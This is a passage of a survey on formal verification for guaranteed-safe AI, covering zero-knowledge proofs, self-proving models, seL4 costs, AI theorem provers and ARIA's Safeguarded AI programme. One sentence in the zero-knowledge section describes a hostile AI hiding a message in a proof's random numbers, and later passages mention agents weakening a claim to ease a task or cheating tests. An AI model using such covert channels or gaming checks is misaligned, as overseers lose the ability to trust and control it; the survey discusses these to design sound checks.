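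Memory has been the main limit on ZKUNSAT. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* tested it on 510 proofs, using problems from a 2002 solver competition because newer problems tend to produce much larger proofs. With 32 gigabytes of memory each for prover and checker, the original system certified 220 proofs and a new version certified 357. The new version groups the steps of a proof into chains of 16 so that the prover has fewer intermediate results to store.

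Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE*, extended the approach to quantified Boolean formulas. They hid conventional proofs rather than use sum-check, which they considered too slow for realistic problems. Their system can also show that the prover has a winning strategy without revealing it. Within 100 seconds, it verified 82 percent of the strategies they could obtain. One set of tests used plans that must reach a goal whatever the environment does, much as a safe controller must cope with nondeterminism. These took up to 20 minutes to verify.

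Zero knowledge protects the prover's secrets, but a hostile AI can still smuggle out information by hiding a message in the random numbers it uses to build the proof.

### Models trained to prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train a language model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed checker that the answer is correct. Their theory covers any interactive proof, but their experiment used a simple task, finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 210 and 45, the answer is 15 and the proof is the pair −1 and 5, which satisfy −1 × 210 + 5 × 45 = 15. Any number that divides both 210 and 45 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 15. The checker only has to confirm that the sum is correct and that 15 divides both numbers.

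A small model with 6.3 million parameters was right 99.8 percent of the time when trained only to answer. When trained on examples of accepted proofs, it gave a correct answer with a valid proof for 60.3 percent of inputs. Including intermediate steps of the calculation in the examples raised this to 96 percent. Rewarding a partly trained model whenever the checker accepted its proof achieved 78.3 percent, but took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for each of the two methods that used example proofs.

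A user can't tell from an accuracy of 99.8 percent whether a particular answer is wrong. If the checker accepts a proof, that answer is certainly right, whatever model produced it, though a small probability of error remains in protocols with random questions. A rejection is much less informative, because the answer may still be right. The best model answered correctly 98.6 percent of the time but proved only 96 percent of its answers, so at least 2.6 percent were right but unproved.

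Greatest common divisors are an easy case because a fast algorithm supplies both the answers and the proofs for training. Training a model the same way to prove safety claims about a large world model would require examples from a prover that can already do the large computation. Training by reward alone doesn't require such examples, but the model must already produce an acceptable proof some of the time.

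## The cost of finding certificates and what AI provers have changed

Before AI models could write proofs, people had to find certificates for large pieces of software themselves, and their records show how much work that can take.

### Verified software before AI provers

The best-known example is seL4, the operating-system core that Ammann cites as evidence that a computer can confine each program to its own memory. Its designers wrote 4,900 lines of abstract specification, a more detailed executable version, and 8,700 lines of C (Klein, 2009). They then used Isabelle to prove that the C code does only what the specification allows, which makes the specification a sound over-approximation of the code. This required showing that every step the C program can take has a matching step in the specification that leaves the two in corresponding states. In the model, user programs can do anything,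 so the proof covers malicious ones too. The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code work correctly.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took a little over two person-years. The proof took about 20, with 11 spent on seL4 itself and nine on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Klein estimated that verifying another kernel in the same way would take six person-years.

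Finding invariants took up most of the work. An invariant is a fact that holds before and after every system call, and the seL4 proof needed more than 150 of them. For example, if object x refers to object y, the kernel can get from y back to x, so when it deletes y, it can find and remove every reference to y. In the first stage of the proof, from the abstract specification to the executable one, 80 percent of the effort went into invariants and 20 percent into matching the steps. An invariant does the same job for a program as V does for the pump, and somebody has to think of it before a machine can check it.

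Proofs also get longer faster than the systems they cover. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. Their sample, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, was 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and a public archive of proofs. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, argues in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his blog microkerneldude, that the same rule should roughly hold for whole systems. He gives these figures, in thousands of lines:

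| System | Method of proof | Code | Specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Interactive | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 |
| CertiKOS | Interactive | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 |
| SeKVM | Interactive | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 |
| Ironclad | Automatic solvers | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 |

The specification of seL4 is 2.9 times as long as SeKVM's, and its proof is 6.9 times as long, not far from the 8.3 times expected if proof length grew with the square of specification length. CertiKOS fits this pattern badly, because its specification is shorter than SeKVM's but its proof is four times as long. Heiser warns against reading too much into so few systems.

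If the work does grow with the square of the specification, dividing a system into ten equal modules that don't interact cuts the total to a tenth. CompCert, a verified C compiler, benefited from this kind of structure because it translates a program in a series of passes, and Xavier Leroy could prove each pass correct separately. Its specification is also short, since the compiled program only has to do what the original does. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that CompCert's code and proof together come to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. In seL4 almost every part depends on every other, so Heiser doubts that dividing it up would have saved much. The ring of pumps is likewise easier to divide than the densely connected pumps.

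Fisher and colleagues describe a programme at DARPA, the American military research agency, that used seL4 to protect real vehicles. At first, professional attackers took control of a small quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote much of its software in a language that rules out common memory errors. The attackers had six weeks and all the source code but couldn't break in. In the next phase, the researchers ran seL4 on the quadcopter and on a Boeing helicopter big enough to carry pilots, with ordinary Linux software in one partition and the critical code in another. The attackers began with full control of the Linux partition but couldn't get out of it or disturb the flight.

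The HACMS programme succeeded without anyone verifying all the software on board. Fisher and colleagues recommend proving only the code that security depends on, and writing that code and its proof together rather than verifying old code. However, they cite a 2006 estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. The May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI* notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, and its main bet is that AI will change this.

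### Theorem proving at the end of 2026

AI has already changed how much work it takes to find proofs in mathematics. On December 4, 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof for one counterexample. The six papers published with it also conclude that there are infinitely many, but the machine check covers only the claim written in Lean.

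In September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. By November 9, Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. A startup, Axiom Math, has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and in the process found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

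In those cases AI translated a proof that people had already found, but for the local smoothing conjecture it both found the proof and translated it. This 1991 conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus. A wave may focus intensely for a moment, but at a typical moment the focusing should be far weaker. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension on October 18 and that a Lean version was ready the next day.

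The company published both on October 26. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts a form of raw research data and asks outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. At level 9 of the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues, a verifier may produce this kind of proof, which people can rely on before anybody understands it.

#### What a proof costs to find

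The amount of computation a search takes varies enormously. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, puts the computing cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. The Next Web reports that in September OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions can break down in finite time. That is about a hundred years of work for a single agent.

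The largest sample comes from October 6, when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Only 21 percent of the results are counterexamples. The others are mostly general proofs, which cover every case, as a safety certificate must. So AI provers can find both single examples that are easy to check and short arguments for claims about infinitely many cases.

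But OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it made no publishable progress on more than nine in ten of them. Experts had already failed on these problems, so the rate is a poor guide to how a prover would do on routine engineering. It does show that a superhuman prover can still fail on most of the problems it is given.

Proof search for everyday formalisation is now cheap and reliable enough for one person to manage. Scott Armstrong, a mathematician in Paris, describes his method in *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026). One agent maps the proof, with an arrow from each statement to those that depend on it. It then writes the important statements in Lean and freezes them, so that no agent can later make the task easier by changing the claim. Up to 12 other agents write the proofs. Armstrong gives most of the writing to a very cheap model that gets about 80 percent of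 it right, and stronger models fix the rest. He and his collaborators used this method to formalise a well-known theorem about fluid flow, producing 414,000 lines in about 48 hours with ordinary subscriptions.

This is strong evidence for one premise of guaranteed-safe AI, that unreliable workers can produce a reliable result if the checker is reliable. A reliable checker also helps with training. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple points out that a trusted proof kernel is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof must cover all cases.

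AI provers have improved fast enough to make older systems outdated. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning. In 2024, it spent up to three days on a single problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

#### Longer proofs and more checking

Now that proofs are easier to find, checkers have more to check. Anthropic's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had about 13 million lines, 65 times as many as the original seL4 proof. When writing a line takes almost no effort, agents have little reason to look for a shorter proof unless someone rewards them for it.

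The checker must also run on every attempt, including the failures. Armstrong runs his agents on a server with many processors, and warns that one or two large projects can overload it because all the agents compile Lean code at once. His server handles only the checking, since the AI models run on the AI companies' computers. A plan that calls the checker throughout training would face the same demand on a much larger scale.

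### AI-written code with proofs

Results on software are less dramatic, partly because many come from models that are now old. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026) finds that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex write better Coq proofs about software than purpose-built systems do. Two of those systems, both from 2026, had proved 48 percent of a sample of 100 theorems and 33 percent of a set of about 11,900, respectively.

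Most of the other measurements use Dafny, a programming language whose compiler passes proof obligations to an automatic solver. The programmer writes the code, the specification and some hints, such as invariants, and the solver works out the rest of the proof. In Lean, an AI usually has to supply much more of the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The success rate was 82 percent in Dafny, 27 percent in Lean, and between the two in Verus, a verifier for Rust. Most of the tasks take fewer than 100 lines. The Lean figure predates the models that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, so it is probably far too low for current models.

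An easier test leaves the program and its specification in place and removes only the hints. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best score for a single model on this test rose from about 68 percent to 89 percent, and for 96 percent of the tasks, at least one of the models tested succeeded. The paper cautions that the test doesn't cover faulty specifications or proofs that must fit into a large existing codebase.

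In the spring of 2026, AI provers were still weak on large bodies of code. *PROMISE* (2026) notes that they had often proved fewer than 30 percent of the medium-sized lemmas in seL4 and a verified file system. These proofs depend heavily on each other, so a prover has to find the few relevant facts among thousands. Armstrong's map of dependencies addresses the same difficulty in mathematics, and his projects are larger than the seL4 proof. The method will probably carry over to kernels, though the agents can't copy a kernel's invariants from a textbook.

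#### A proof of the wrong thing

As proofs get easier to find, more of the remaining work goes into deciding what to prove. Heiser's example is a program that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification only requires an output of the right length, in increasing order, a program that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies it. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input rules this program out, but another one could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. The specification also has to require that each number occurs equally often in both lists. Every added requirement makes the proof longer, although the code stays the same.

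*AxDafny* (2026) shows that verified programs can fail in practice when their specifications don't cover speed. Its AI system produced verified programs for 75 of 100 easy programming problems and 52 of 100 medium ones. When the researchers translated these programs into Python and ran the problems' original tests, only 32 of the easy ones and 6 of the medium ones passed. All the others ran out of time or memory, and none failed by giving a wrong answer. In a car's controller, a correct answer that comes too late may be as bad as a wrong one.

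Mathematicians have the same problem with definitions. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of the October results, but four days after the release they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Meta published formal versions of 26 textbooks in May 2026, and Quanta Magazine reports that these versions were full of errors. People have to check that each formal statement matches what was meant, and faster provers create more statements to check.

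### From software to pumps and grids

Software suits this method unusually well because a program's text determines what it will do, as long as the compiler and hardware behave as expected. Where the hardware was hard to describe, Klein's team assumed that parts of the machine's state could change in any way, and could still complete the proof. For the pumping station, knowing only that a pump may degrade at any time isn't enough to put a useful bound on its risk. Somebody has to measure how often it degrades, and measure again as the seals wear.

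A shortage of formal libraries has been another serious obstacle. Tools and libraries took up nine of the 20 person-years spent on seL4, and fewer libraries exist for random physical systems than for software or pure mathematics. ARIA is funding some of the missing theory through 22 listed projects, including one on supermartingale certificates and one on a general framework for stochastic models. Armstrong's experience suggests that this obstacle will soon matter much less. If agents can formalise the theory of fluid equations in two days, they can probably do the same for pumps and power lines, at least where a textbook contains the mathematics.

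AI provers help much less when the length of the certificate grows exponentially with the size of the system. Suppose AI cuts the work of writing proofs by a factor of 100. If that work grows with the square of the specification's length, engineers can handle a specification ten times as long with the same effort, which would be a huge gain for software. But if the certificate is a table of joint states, each extra pump makes it four times as long, so the same reduction in work allows only three more pumps.

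AI can find a better kind of certificate. For the ring of 30 pumps, two well-chosen numbers replaced a table of all the joint states. An engineer might have missed them, and an AI that routinely finds such patterns would make many hopeless cases easy. The general proofs among OpenAI's October results are a good reason to expect this. But no amount of search can find a short certificate for a claim that has none, and unless NP = coNP, every proof system has such claims.

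A failed search also cannot show that no short certificate exists, since a better model might soon find one. Even a fast search can take hours, so better provers help most with controllers that engineers certify in advance.

### The change of course at ARIA

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was the largest planned test of whether this approach works for physical systems. As described in its 2024 thesis, the programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper. It had three strands, for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. In its call for the machine-learning strand, ARIA (2025) offered £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop AI that could write world models and find certificates.

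ARIA cancelled that strand in the autumn of 2025, shortly before the application deadline. In the interview ARIA published in November, Dalrymple said that each new frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills without special funding, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA put the £18 million into an expanded tools strand.

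ARIA then changed the applications strand, dropping a planned call for projects on physical systems and making cybersecurity the priority. The reason given on its programme page is that AI had advanced faster than projected, which disproved the hypothesis that companies might keep dangerous models off the open market. Dalrymple had also argued that the programme needed to have an effect sooner, and that people learn from mistakes much faster in information technology. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. He later became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

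She adds in her May 2026 thesis that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely in the time available, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Energy, transport and medical devices remain later targets.

#### Infrastructure for checking

The thesis predicts that AI agents will work on proofs several orders of magnitude larger than any so far, and it treats checking them as a separate engineering problem. ARIA wants a database in which adding a fact and checking its proof are the same operation, so that everything in it is proved. Checking would be incremental and would run in parallel rather than through a single kernel's queue. It would also run close to the AI that writes the proofs, so that the AI gets results quickly. Each agent would have its own copy of the data, and the system would merge the copies later.

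Incremental checking can save a lot of time when changes stay local. Fisher and colleagues give the example of Facebook's tool Infer, which took four hours to analyse the company's phone apps but less than ten minutes to analyse a single change. However, Infer checks only for a few simple kinds of error. At the pumping station, incremental checking would help with a sum of separate certificates, but much less with a table of joint states. Parallel checking likewise suits the 13 million lines of a Fermat proof better than a certificate that quadruples in size with each added pump.

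#### Results so far and what they are evidence for

The programme has supported the work on neural certificates for circuits and on the mathematics for combining Lyapunov functions. One applications team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of those chains. The cybersecurity call closed on July 1, 2026. In early December, ARIA was still promising on its funding page to name the winners in the coming months. By then it had also opened a rolling call, in which teams will build verified components in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break them.

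None of ARIA's stated reasons for changing course suggests that certificates for physical systems had proved too long or too hard to check, so citing the change as a failed experiment would be a mistake. The first reason even supports the plan, because Dalrymple expected general models to become good at formal proof without ARIA's help, and they did within a year.

The change doesn't count as a success for physical systems either, because the projects that might have produced one never began. The programme has moved to cybersecurity, where exact models exist and HACMS had already shown that the approach works. Ammann's thesis cites the urgent need for better cybersecurity and the field's "unusually strong potential to expand what is possible", which suggests that tractability played some part in the choice. If the new teams succeed, they will show that AI can verify much larger programs than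 seL4 at a reasonable price. A grid with random demand and failing parts would still need its own demonstration, and the thesis leaves open how quickly the programme can move from software to physical systems.
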